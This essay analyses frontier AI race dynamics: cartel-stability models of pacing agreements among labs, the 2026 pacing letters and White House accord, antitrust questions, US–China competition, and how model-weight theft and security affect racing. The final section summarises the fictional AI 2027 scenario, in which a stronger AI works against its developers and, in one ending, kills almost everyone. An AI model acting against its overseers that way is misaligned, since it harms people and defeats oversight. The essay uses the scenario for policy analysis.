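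Polborn's result that the most reckless player sets the level of restriction for everyone is a weaker reason to keep thieves out than it first appears, because the model assumes that all players are equally strong at a given level of restriction. Suppose two labs put a value of 0.5 on winning, and a thief joins that is only a quarter as strong as either of them. Its chance of winning is about 11%, so it gains little from loosening its restrictions. To be more tempted than the labs to do so, it would have to value winning more than twice as much as they do. That is possible for a government that fears for its survival, but less likely for a criminal group that wants to sell access to the model.

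Under Gan's formulas, a lab with a sixteenth of the others' computing power, roughly the ratio the Institute for Progress gives for China and the United States, would need almost 37 months for the takeoff period instead of 18. Its chance of winning the prize against three full-sized labs would be about 8%, and the others would have practically no reason to change their speed. If each lab's danger at a given speed stays the same, the smaller lab would raise the total risk from 75% to about 78%, much less than a full-sized fourth lab would.

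That figure is probably too low for a developer that steals a model. It is based on a latecomer that starts from the beginning and learns as much about safety each month as the others do. A thief that takes a model from the middle of the period skips the months in which its victim learned to handle such a model, and it may get the weights without the safety knowledge that goes with them. It would then have a dangerous model sooner than it could have trained one on its own chips, and it would know less than its victim about how to control it.

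## Whether fewer developers agree on limits more easily

Developers could also slow the race by agreeing on a common limit, such as a maximum pace for building stronger models or safety tests that everyone must pass before building them. Economists expect small groups to keep such agreements more easily, mainly because each member has a larger share of the benefits to lose. The standard argument comes from the theory of cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to keep prices high.

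### When an agreement can hold

Suppose *N* equal firms earn a joint profit of 1 in each period as long as they all keep the agreement, so each gets 1/*N*. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit once. The others then stop cooperating for good, competition eliminates the profit, and the cheater gets nothing more. Let δ be what a profit of 1 in the next period is worth to a firm today. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

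(1/*N*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/[*N*(1 − δ)],

and cheating is worth 1. A firm therefore keeps the agreement if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. The four to six frontier developers of late 2026 would need 0.75 to 0.83. Firms that meet this condition may still fail to reach an agreement, because the formula covers only whether one could survive.

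For AI companies, δ also depends on whether they expect the race to continue. A company that thinks its next model will give it a permanent lead has no reason to fear punishment later. Its δ is close to 0, so it would break an agreement even with a single rival.

The formula assumes that everyone notices cheating after one period. If detection takes *k* periods, the cheater collects the whole profit *k* times, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*. Suppose a profit loses 5% of its value for each month a firm has to wait for it.

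| Months until the others notice | Largest group that can keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 |

At that rate, four developers would have to catch a cheater within about five and a half months, and six developers within three and a half. Firms can usually see when a rival cuts its prices, but they may not notice that an AI company has moved chips from serving customers to research until it releases a stronger model. Gan cites a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace if they can hide their capabilities.

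Members of a group are also rarely equal. A firm that gets a share *s* of the profit needs a δ of at least 1 − *s* to keep to the agreement. If two firms split the profit 90 to 10, the smaller one is as tempted to cheat as one of ten equal firms. A cartel can solve this by giving the smaller firm a larger share. That is harder with a limit on AI development, because a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the ranking, so the company in fourth place would be agreeing to stay there.

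Finally, an outsider may catch up and take the profit. If the chance of this is *h* in each period, *N* firms can keep an agreement only if δ(1 − *h*) is at least 1 − 1/*N*. With a δ of 0.85 and no outsiders, five firms can keep an agreement. If *h* is 10%, δ(1 − *h*) falls to about 0.77, which is enough for four firms but not for five.

Theft raises *h* because it gives outsiders a quick way to catch up. Better security can therefore help an agreement survive even if the number of members stays the same. But it can't reduce *h* to zero, since Moonshot and Amazon apparently came close to the frontier without stealing weights.

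### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

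The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all labs slow down, but any lab that slows down alone loses. OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials.

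Gan's model gives an idea of how little one lab can do on its own. In it, three labs each spend half of their computing power on research, and the assumed risk of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and calculates how the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows down | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
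| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the share that would be best for the three labs together. A lab that adopts that share alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

The number of labs also affects how rivals respond when one lab makes a small cut. Gan found that, with *N* labs, rivals slow down too if the prize for commercial leadership is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business that each lab keeps anyway. This threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. Gan assumes a prize worth 3 times that business, so a single rival would slow down too, two rivals would not react, and three would speed up. This result supports the idea that restraint spreads more easily in a very small group, but it applies only to small changes by labs that start out level.

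Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But labs in Gan's model choose their speed only once, so they can't punish a cheater later. Real companies can respond to one another, so a pledge among a few of them might last if they noticed cheating quickly.

### What the companies agreed in 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

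Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI therefore matched the one step that a company can take alone without slowing down much.

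Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not support a joint slowdown. Clubic's French report *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* summarises his argument that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. The argument is good for faults that customers notice but weak for disasters that also harm people who never bought the product, which are the risks that worried Amodei.

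On 29 September, Zuckerberg nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories promised four layers of control:

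- internal monitoring of their models,
- a team that checks whether the monitoring works,
- an independent outside auditor,
- an independent board committee that receives the reports.

They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common auditor or testing method.

The accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects labs to race as fast as before. In his model, audits can still reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same share would lower it to 4%. The reduction is smaller without the rule because labs respond to greater safety by racing faster. Gan did not model how well audits work, and the accord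 does not require companies to publish audit results.

The small number of companies probably helped. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, the four American developers with the strongest models, signed the accord within 17 days of Amodei's essay, and the first three had already been discussing safety for several weeks. Thirty companies would have been much harder to bring together. But the accord was acceptable partly because it required so little, and the president who hosted the signing had rejected a slowdown.

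The companies' positions in the race only partly explain their views. Meta was behind the leaders, which fits the idea that companies that are behind dislike rules that freeze the ranking. But xAI was further behind, and Musk supported Amodei.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic thus wants a legal wait four to six times as long as the one it accepts alone, as one would expect from a company whose rivals are close.

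So far there is little sign that others have followed its example. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That is weak evidence about Google's pace, because Google may have trained the models before the accord, and Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 in November.

### Competition law

The conditions that help a few companies agree on a limit also help them agree on prices, so competition authorities watch such industries closely. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict output. A pacing agreement could fall under that ban, and existing protections for joint research would only partly cover it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

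*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published before 2026, set out four schemes for developers to pause together when a model proves dangerous. In one, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. The paper named competition law as the main legal obstacle. The legal position has since become less clear because, according to aicentral in *The "Safety" Cartel*, the US government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

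Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" to let companies hold certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one. Those talks seem to have been about safety cooperation, not a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a joint slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

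Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, thought everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He suspected they wanted barriers against newcomers, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Lawyers mostly agree that companies may share information about threats. The competition authorities accepted this for cyberattacks in a 2014 policy statement. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, agreements about release dates, investment or the pace of development are legally riskier, but each company remains free to slow down alone. New guidance from the authorities would give companies only limited protection, because private parties could still sue. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed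 an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. As Asianet Newsable describes it, the proposal does not cover agreements on the pace of development.

Some lawyers think a slowdown could be legal without an antitrust exemption. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about a slowdown at all. He suggests they should have developed safety procedures together and let slower releases follow.

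A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of these problems, since the companies would not need an agreement with each other. The law would also serve as the common rule in Gan's model. Having fewer developers would then matter mainly because inspectors would have fewer companies to check.

### Chinese developers and the Chinese government

An American law would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and Raschka's index put the gap at about three months in early December. American companies would probably lose their lead if they slowed down for longer than that and Chinese companies did not. Amodei would therefore combine pacing with tighter controls on chips and better protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's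 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Security helps here by making a slowdown less harmful to the companies that accept it. But even perfect weight security would extend a company's lead over a rival that can download open models by only about three to five months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and the government has other ways to restrain China, so companies have room to be more careful.

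The measures that reassure American companies give China a reason to refuse limits. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newsletter also quotes Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown, which is that "whoever wins AI wins".

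An agreement between the two governments would be the easiest case in the textbook formula, because there are only two parties and each can make rules for its own companies. A δ of 0.5 is enough if each side notices cheating at once, but neither can easily see what the other's companies are training. If a profit loses 5% of its value for each month it is delayed, two parties can keep an agreement only if they detect cheating within about 13 months. Hidden training could take longer to discover, especially if a government helped to hide it.

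During the Chinese president's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help both countries respond to an accident, but to enforce a limit on the speed of AI development, they would also need a way to check each other's data centres.

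## How protection from theft changes the reward for winning

Better security can help a small group of developers keep to an agreement, but without one, it increases the reward for winning the race. A company or country that builds the most capable AI gains less if a rival steals a copy a month later, and the rival loses less by coming second. Weak security therefore gives both less reason to hurry.

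Peter Jordan's *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so few people would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to race would be huge. Jordan thinks the real world lies between these extremes and that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive.

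### A small example

Suppose two rivals are each trying to build a powerful model first. A winner who keeps the model to itself gets 100, and the loser gets 0. If the loser steals the model, each gets 40, because competition between them uses up some of its value. If theft happens with probability *q*, the winner can expect 100 − 60*q* and the loser 40*q*. The gap between winning and losing is

100 × (1 − *q*).

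| Probability of theft | Winner expects | Loser expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 88 | 8 | 80 |
| 40% | 76 | 16 | 60 |
| 60% | 64 | 24 | 40 |
| 80% | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Now suppose each rival can rush, which lowers its own payoff by 15 because of the extra spending and the extra danger. If both rush or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, its chance is 75%. Rushing therefore adds 25 percentage points to a rival's chance of winning whatever the other does, and it is worthwhile if a quarter of the gap is more than 15. Both rivals rush whenever *q* is below 40%.

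If better security lowers *q* from 60% to 20%, it starts a race that leaves both players worse off. Without the change, each player's expected payoff is 44, the average of 64 and 24. With it, the average of 88 and 8 is 48, but subtracting the cost of rushing leaves each player with 33.

But lowering *q* from 90% to 60% would change nothing, since neither player would rush at either level. Lowering it from 30% to 0% would also change nothing, since both would already be rushing. The effect of security on the race therefore depends on how likely theft is to begin with, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

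The example also leaves out what a thief does with the model. Jordan notes that the case for security is much stronger for someone who mainly worries about misuse. The example assumes that each player knows how close the other is, but rivals who cannot steal may have to guess.

### When no lab can get ahead

Gan's model of the AI race includes a case in which no lab can get ahead, though it does not include theft. In this case, every lab immediately publishes all its findings on how to make AI models more capable, so all labs work from the same frontier. This removes both of the forces that make labs race in Gan's model.

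- A lab's research now brings the finish forward for everyone, so it no longer improves the lab's chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership. With three labs, that chance stays at one third.
- A lab no longer ignores most of the danger it creates. When one of three labs does more research, it adds a third of the danger that the same increase by all three would add, but it also saves only a third of the time. The two thirds cancel, so the lab weighs danger against time exactly as a single decision-maker for the whole industry would.

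Labs then slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together. The minimum danger that a month's delay must avoid for a lab to accept it falls from 8.3% to 0.25%.

Gan also calculates a version in which each month of head start counts for half as much as in his main one. A year's lead then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6 instead of 2.5. The hurdle for accepting delay drops to about 4.5% a month, and labs cut research from 50% of their computing power to 8%.

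| Three labs | Computing power spent on research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start counts double | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Main version | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Head start counts half | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Head start counts for nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All findings published at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Theft plausibly makes a head start count for less. If theft happened half the time and wiped out the leader's head start, a head start would be worth roughly half as much, as in the third row. Theft might instead shrink the prize, but the result would be similar. When Gan lowers the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain from a half to a quarter, labs also spend about 8% on research.

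Gan does not draw this inference from the model. Better security would then move labs up the table. Gan chose the value of a head start to fit labs that spend half their computing power on research, so the main version arguably already accounts for the theft that real labs expect. If better security doubled the value of a head start, labs would do as much research as the model allows, but the probability of catastrophe would rise only from 75% to 81%, because it is already high when labs race.

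The value of a head start also matters less if AI is less dangerous than Gan's main version assumes. When he lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, labs that gain nothing from a head start still spend 5.2% of their computing power on research, compared with 0.33% in the main version.

### How theft differs from publication

Publication gives everyone access to each other's findings, whereas a thief takes the victim's work and keeps its own secret. Each side still has its own model and can ignore most of the danger it creates for the other. So even very frequent theft would bring labs closer to the fourth row of Gan's table than to the last one.

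When only one side can steal, theft also weakens the victim's incentive to rush more than the thief's. If B can steal from A but A cannot steal from B in the two-player example, the gap between winning and losing is 100 − 60*q* for A and 100 − 40*q* for B. A stops rushing when *q* is above 67%. B rushes at any *q* below 100%, because it keeps the whole prize if it wins and gains from theft only if it loses. If two countries have very different security, the more secure one may therefore race no matter how poorly its rival protects its models.

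Theft also comes late, and until then the winner has the model to itself and can earn money from it or use it for research. Suppose a model earns its 100 evenly over six months, after which a newer model replaces it. If a rival is certain to steal the model after four months, the winner will already have collected two thirds of the prize, so the gap is 67 and both players still rush.

Gan's model leaves out the possibility that the leader's rivals are in other countries. Gan notes that published findings would reach foreign rivals too, and that limiting publication to domestic labs would require keeping foreigners out. If a foreign government steals a model from the leading American lab, the other American labs do not get it, so the leader keeps its advantage over them and has as much reason to race them as before.

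Finally, a thief may speed up because it now has a better chance of winning. In Gan's formula for two labs, a lab three years behind has a 6% chance of winning, and finishing a month sooner adds only 0.4 percentage points. If a theft puts it one month behind, its chance is 48%, and finishing a month sooner adds 1.9 points, over four times as much. But a lab six months behind already gains 1.8 points from finishing a month sooner, so theft hardly changes its incentive. Leading Chinese labs are about six months behind, so theft is more likely to speed up a newcomer with plenty of chips and a poor model than to speed up Moonshot or Alibaba.

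Better security also increases the reward for winning less than the two extremes suggest. Rivals can download open-weight models, so even perfect weight security would slow them by only a few months.

### Why companies invest in models that others can steal

Jordan noticed that his argument wrongly implies that investors would be unwilling to pay for AGI. Several governments could probably steal models from the leading labs, so investors would immediately have to share what they paid for. Yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round with the explicit goal of building AGI. Jordan said this confused him, and he found it equally mysterious that anyone pays to build open-weight models.

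A developer whose model is stolen may still keep most of its revenue. A government that stole the model would need enough chips to serve the developer's customers, and many American companies would not send their data to a Chinese service that ran stolen software. The developer would also keep assets that a thief cannot copy from a file, such as its data centres, staff and customer relationships. Investors may expect labs to tighten security before their models become valuable enough to steal.

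Open-weight models suggest that companies value exclusive possession of their weights less than the argument assumes. Moonshot and Alibaba have paid to train strong models and then published the weights. If a company can profit from a model that anyone may download, the risk that a foreign intelligence service will copy its model is unlikely to deter it from training one.

The reward argument is therefore stronger for governments than for companies. A government seeking a military advantage over a rival loses much of it when the rival gets the same model, while a company selling subscriptions may lose very little. Companies currently set the pace and pay most of the costs, so weak security probably does little to slow the race. That could change if governments took over the leading projects or funded them mainly for military reasons.

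### What happens to research when a leader expects spies

*Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models a leader that fears theft. Firm A, the leader, tries to make a breakthrough that may be impossible. Firm B cannot do this research, but it can turn a breakthrough into a product if it learns of one. At the start, B decides how much to invest in secretly infiltrating A. The first firm to bring the product to market gets the whole reward.

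The longer A works without success, the less likely it thinks a breakthrough is, and it gives up when that likelihood falls below

*k* / (*ηV*),

where *k* is the cost of research, *η* is how quickly a possible breakthrough arrives and *V* is what A expects to earn from one. The fear of spies lowers *V*, so A gives up sooner. Suppose the two firms are equally fast at developing the product, each finishing at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the discount rate is 5%. If A would give up at a likelihood of 10% with no spy, it gives up at about 13% when it thinks there is an even chance of a spy, and at 19% when it is certain of one.

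A bigger reward can also lead to less research. It encourages A to continue for longer but also gives B more reason to spy, and the second effect can outweigh the first. For AI, this means the probability of theft is likely to rise with the value of the models, so *q* would not stay fixed as in the example above.

Weight theft looks more like a variant in which B can look at A's work only once and chooses when to do it. B wants to look after there is something to steal but before A is on the market. A works at a moderate speed during the period when B might look, and at full speed the rest of the time. This is the model's closest result to the claim that the threat of theft slows a leader down. But A has no competitor in research, so the model cannot show how theft affects a race between two labs that can both reach the frontier.

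Data on real thefts offer some evidence that victims do less research. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from American firms, 126 of which succeeded. It compares victims with other firms in the same industry before and after the theft. Within five years, the victims' revenue and research and development (R&D) spending were both about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been. Firms where the attempt failed showed no such drop, which suggests that the theft itself caused the damage.

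The evidence that theft reduces R&D is weaker than the evidence that it reduces revenue. The fall in R&D took years to appear, and a direct comparison of successful and failed thefts could not confirm it. It also appeared only in industries with many competitors. Kao and Tadepalli think that leaders in concentrated industries still earn enough after a theft to pay for their research. Frontier AI has four to six developers, so it looks more like these concentrated industries. Revenue also fell most in industries that spend little on R&D, perhaps because a stolen technology stays valuable for longer there. AI developers spend heavily on R&D, so theft may reduce their revenue less.

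Even where R&D fell, it was probably because victims had less money. The reward argument is about firms that slow down because they expect a theft, which the study did not measure. The victims also changed little about how they managed their research, and kept patenting with foreign inventors and hiring Chinese scientists with advanced degrees.

How much a theft hurts the victim is also disputed. In *Surprisingly Small*, Searle and Vivian (2021) studied listed firms named as victims in American criminal trade-secret cases and found a much smaller effect on their performance. Both studies cover only thefts that became public, and unnoticed thefts may have done more or less harm.

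### What theft did to East Germany's own research

The reward argument also implies that a rival who can steal has less reason to do its own research. The best evidence on this comes from East Germany, whose Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) ran a large network of informants in Western companies and universities. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's database to measure what the stolen information was worth.

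The database covers 189,725 pieces of information, each with its date, source and some keywords. Glitz and Meyersson describe the method in detail in a 2017 version of the paper. They used the keywords to assign the information to 16 industrial sectors. Then they compared how much information each sector received with how its productivity changed relative to the same sector in West Germany over the next three years. They measured productivity as total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They also took account of patenting in both countries and how far behind each sector was at the start.

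East German sectors that received more stolen information caught up with West Germany faster or fell behind more slowly. The Stasi may have targeted sectors that were about to change anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis in two ways that reduce this problem. One used only the flow of information expected from informants already active in 1970, and the other used the information lost when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main analysis. The stolen information had no clear effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, none of which received it.

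The 2020 paper estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version implied only about 6%, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. A small number of especially valuable items accounted for most of the effect.

East Germany also did less of its own research in the sectors that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson had no figures for R&D spending by sector, so they used patent applications as a substitute. More stolen information was followed by significantly fewer East German patent applications, while West German applications did not change. The result is a little fragile because there were only 16 sectors, and under a more cautious statistical test, an effect this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But the result agrees with the Stasi's estimate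 that espionage had saved the country 75 million marks in R&D spending.

The 2017 paper also simulates what would have happened without espionage. East Germany's relative productivity would have been about 8% lower if it had kept patenting at the same rate, and about 6% lower if it had done more of its own research to compensate. On these figures, the extra research could have replaced roughly a quarter of what it gained by stealing.

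This supports the claim that theft makes a follower put less effort into its own research, but East Germany differed from an AI lab in important ways. Its state-owned companies sent the Stasi lists of the technology they wanted and did not have to beat Western firms to market. They took few customers from West German firms, which may be why West German patenting did not fall. A Chinese AI lab competes with both Chinese and American labs, so it would have good reason to spend any money it saved by stealing a model on its next one. A stolen AI model could also do some of the thief's research, which a stolen chip design could not.

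Electronics is the closest parallel to AI because the technology changed so quickly, and the Stasi targeted it far more than any other sector. West German productivity in electronics was 376% higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. Without espionage, the 1989 figure would have been about 562%. Theft kept East Germany from falling much further behind, but it never put the two countries on equal terms, whereas it does in the two-player example. If stolen AI models help a follower in the same limited way, the leader keeps much of the reward for staying ahead, and weak security does less to reduce the incentive to race.

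## What theft does to a leader's lead

Weak security may reduce the reward for winning, but it also shortens the lead of whoever is ahead. A leader with a rival close behind cannot easily stop to test a model or fix a problem in it. The effect of a theft on safety therefore depends on how much of the lead it removes and whether the leader would have used that time to test and fix its models.

### A rival with a fifth of the chips

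In an online discussion among people who follow AI safety, one participant tried to estimate the lost time. In the participant's hypothetical, X, a company or country, has an AI that can do about 90% of AI research tasks. X estimates that at full speed it could use this AI to train a much better model in about 4 months, and that model could train a roughly superintelligent one in another 4. X's 80% range for each step is 2 to 8 months.

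X's rival Y has a fifth as much computing power, so the participant assumes that each step takes Y five times as long, or 20 months. X knows less about Y than about itself, so X's range for each of Y's steps is wider, from 5 to 80 months. If Y has the weights of X's AI, Y can start at once. Otherwise it first needs 12 to 24 months to build a similar AI. The participant concludes that X would have 17 months to handle the final stretch if its weights were safe, and 5 months if they were not.

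Those two figures mix one step with two. Five months is the least time Y might need for a single step, but Y has to take both steps to reach superintelligence, just as X does. Adding them up gives this:

| | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| X at full speed | 8 months | 4 to 16 months |
| Y with X's weights | 40 months | 10 to 160 months |
| Y without X's weights | 58 months | 22 to 184 months |

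With the weights, Y might finish in month 10 while X might need until month 16, so X cannot rule out losing. Without them, Y needs at least 22 months, and X wins even if its own work goes slowly. X therefore has 22 months if its weights are secure and 10 if they are stolen, rather than 17 and 5. Security still gains X 12 months, but X's position after a theft is less desperate than it would be with only 5 months, because its 8-month sprint fits within 10 months with two to spare.

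The table assumes that if X misjudges how long one step takes, it misjudges the other by the same factor. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel. X would then need about 5 to 14 months and Y at least 18, so the ranges would not overlap even after a theft. That probably overstates how secure X's lead is, because whatever makes AI research unexpectedly fast or slow is likely to affect both steps.

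Overlapping ranges also reveal little about how likely Y is to win. One can estimate that probability by treating each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and assuming that X's errors about itself are unrelated to its errors about Y. The middle column below adds a case in which Y builds a similar AI after six months, a delay closer to the measured lag of followers.

| Chance that Y finishes first | Y steals the weights | Y needs 6 months to catch up | Y needs 12 to 24 months |
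|---|---|---|---|
| X works at full speed | 9% | 3% | Under 1% |
| X spends half its computing power on safety | 22% | 14% | 5% |

Theft makes X more likely to lose in every case. But if Y can catch up in six months without stealing the weights, security hardly changes how much caution adds to X's risk of losing. Spending half its computing power on safety raises that risk by 13 percentage points if Y has the weights and by 11 if it does not. X is more likely to lose if it is careful and its weights are safe than if it is hasty and Y has stolen them. Security greatly reduces the risk that caution adds only if it keeps Y a year or more behind.

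Y's computing power matters at least as much. If Y has a sixteenth of X's, as the Institute for Progress estimates for China, its chance after a theft falls to about 1% against a hasty X and 4% against a careful one. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of Aschenbrenner's essays, warns that American safety work will be mostly irrelevant if others steal the weights of an AGI. That seems too strong if the thief has so few chips, at least for the first model it steals. However, another participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI this capable might quickly find ways to train equally strong models with far less computing power.

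X's fear also comes largely from not knowing how fast Y is. If X knew that Y was exactly five times slower, it would know that Y could not win from the same starting point. The theft pushes X to hurry only if X finds out about it, although Y is just as close either way.

### Theft first, security afterwards

*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* also claims that security encourages racing. The claim compares a model that anyone can steal with one that nobody can. Another participant in the discussion thought this was the wrong comparison, because he expected extreme security to arrive eventually. He thought the important question was whether it would arrive before or after the first important theft.

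He described how security could arrive too late. A lab builds an AI that speeds up AI research about tenfold, mainly for commercial reasons, and the risk of theft does not deter it. China steals the model at once. The US government then locks down the lab so that China cannot steal the next models. But China's own research is now much faster, and the United States races to build AIs much smarter than humans to stay ahead. If the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger position in negotiations, and could probably have waited longer before building such AIs.

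Tightening security only after a theft combines the drawbacks of weak and strong security. The theft brings the rival closer. The lockdown then stops the loser from copying the next model, which restores the full reward for winning and removes a threat that might have calmed the race.

A lab that neglects security might have to pause work to install it, which would slow the race. The participant doubted that this would happen, especially if AI progress was fast. He also thought the pause might come too early, since he would rather save it until the lab has a transformative AI. A pause then would presumably be more useful because the lab could study the dangerous system itself and use it for safety work.

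Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, expected events to follow roughly this order. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he forecast in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* which models rivals would steal if transformative AI came soon:

| Type of AI | Security he expected | What he expected rivals to do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the labour behind AI research by ten | SL3 at most | Steal it easily, if they want it |
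| Outperforms top human experts | SL4 at most | Probably steal it |
| Far more capable than any human | Better, partly because AIs help with security | Try very hard and fail |

The first row fits the outside reviews that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three. Greenblatt's last row is the most speculative because it depends on AI improving defence faster than it improves attack, and he thinks the effort to steal such a model may be the largest ever.

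If Greenblatt is right, China and the United States will have roughly the same models for a while. Who is ahead will then depend on their chips, how quickly they adapt to a stolen model and how well they use it. He thinks chips matter most, because the AIs themselves can help with the other two. He concludes that export controls have to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them. He would also expect the United States to steal a Chinese company's weights if that company led and kept them private.

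A tenfold increase in research labour does not make progress ten times faster, because researchers also need chips for experiments. If chips are the bottleneck, stealing the first model in Greenblatt's table helps a rival less than it seems to.

A thief gains more by stealing a later model. In the X and Y scenario, Y would need 40 months to finish after stealing the first AI. If Y also stole the improved AI that X finishes in month 4, it would have only one step left and might finish in month 24. If Y stole the final model, the two would differ only in their chips and their skill in using them. Later security is therefore still worthwhile after early failures, and Greenblatt says that strong protection before superintelligence is still very important.

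### The theft in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read fictional forecast from the AI Futures Project, describes a similar sequence. Its leading American company, OpenBrain, develops Agent-2, an AI that triples the speed of the company's algorithmic research. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027, after OpenBrain has shown the model to the US government. Before the theft, the main Chinese developer was about six months behind.

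The government tightens OpenBrain's security with military and intelligence staff, but China already has an AI that speeds up its research. The president also authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, but they do little damage.

Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a much stronger successor is working against them. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using it, and the main argument against stopping is that China is close behind. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the model, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee goes back to older, safer models, and the government gives OpenBrain the chips of other American companies to protect its lead.

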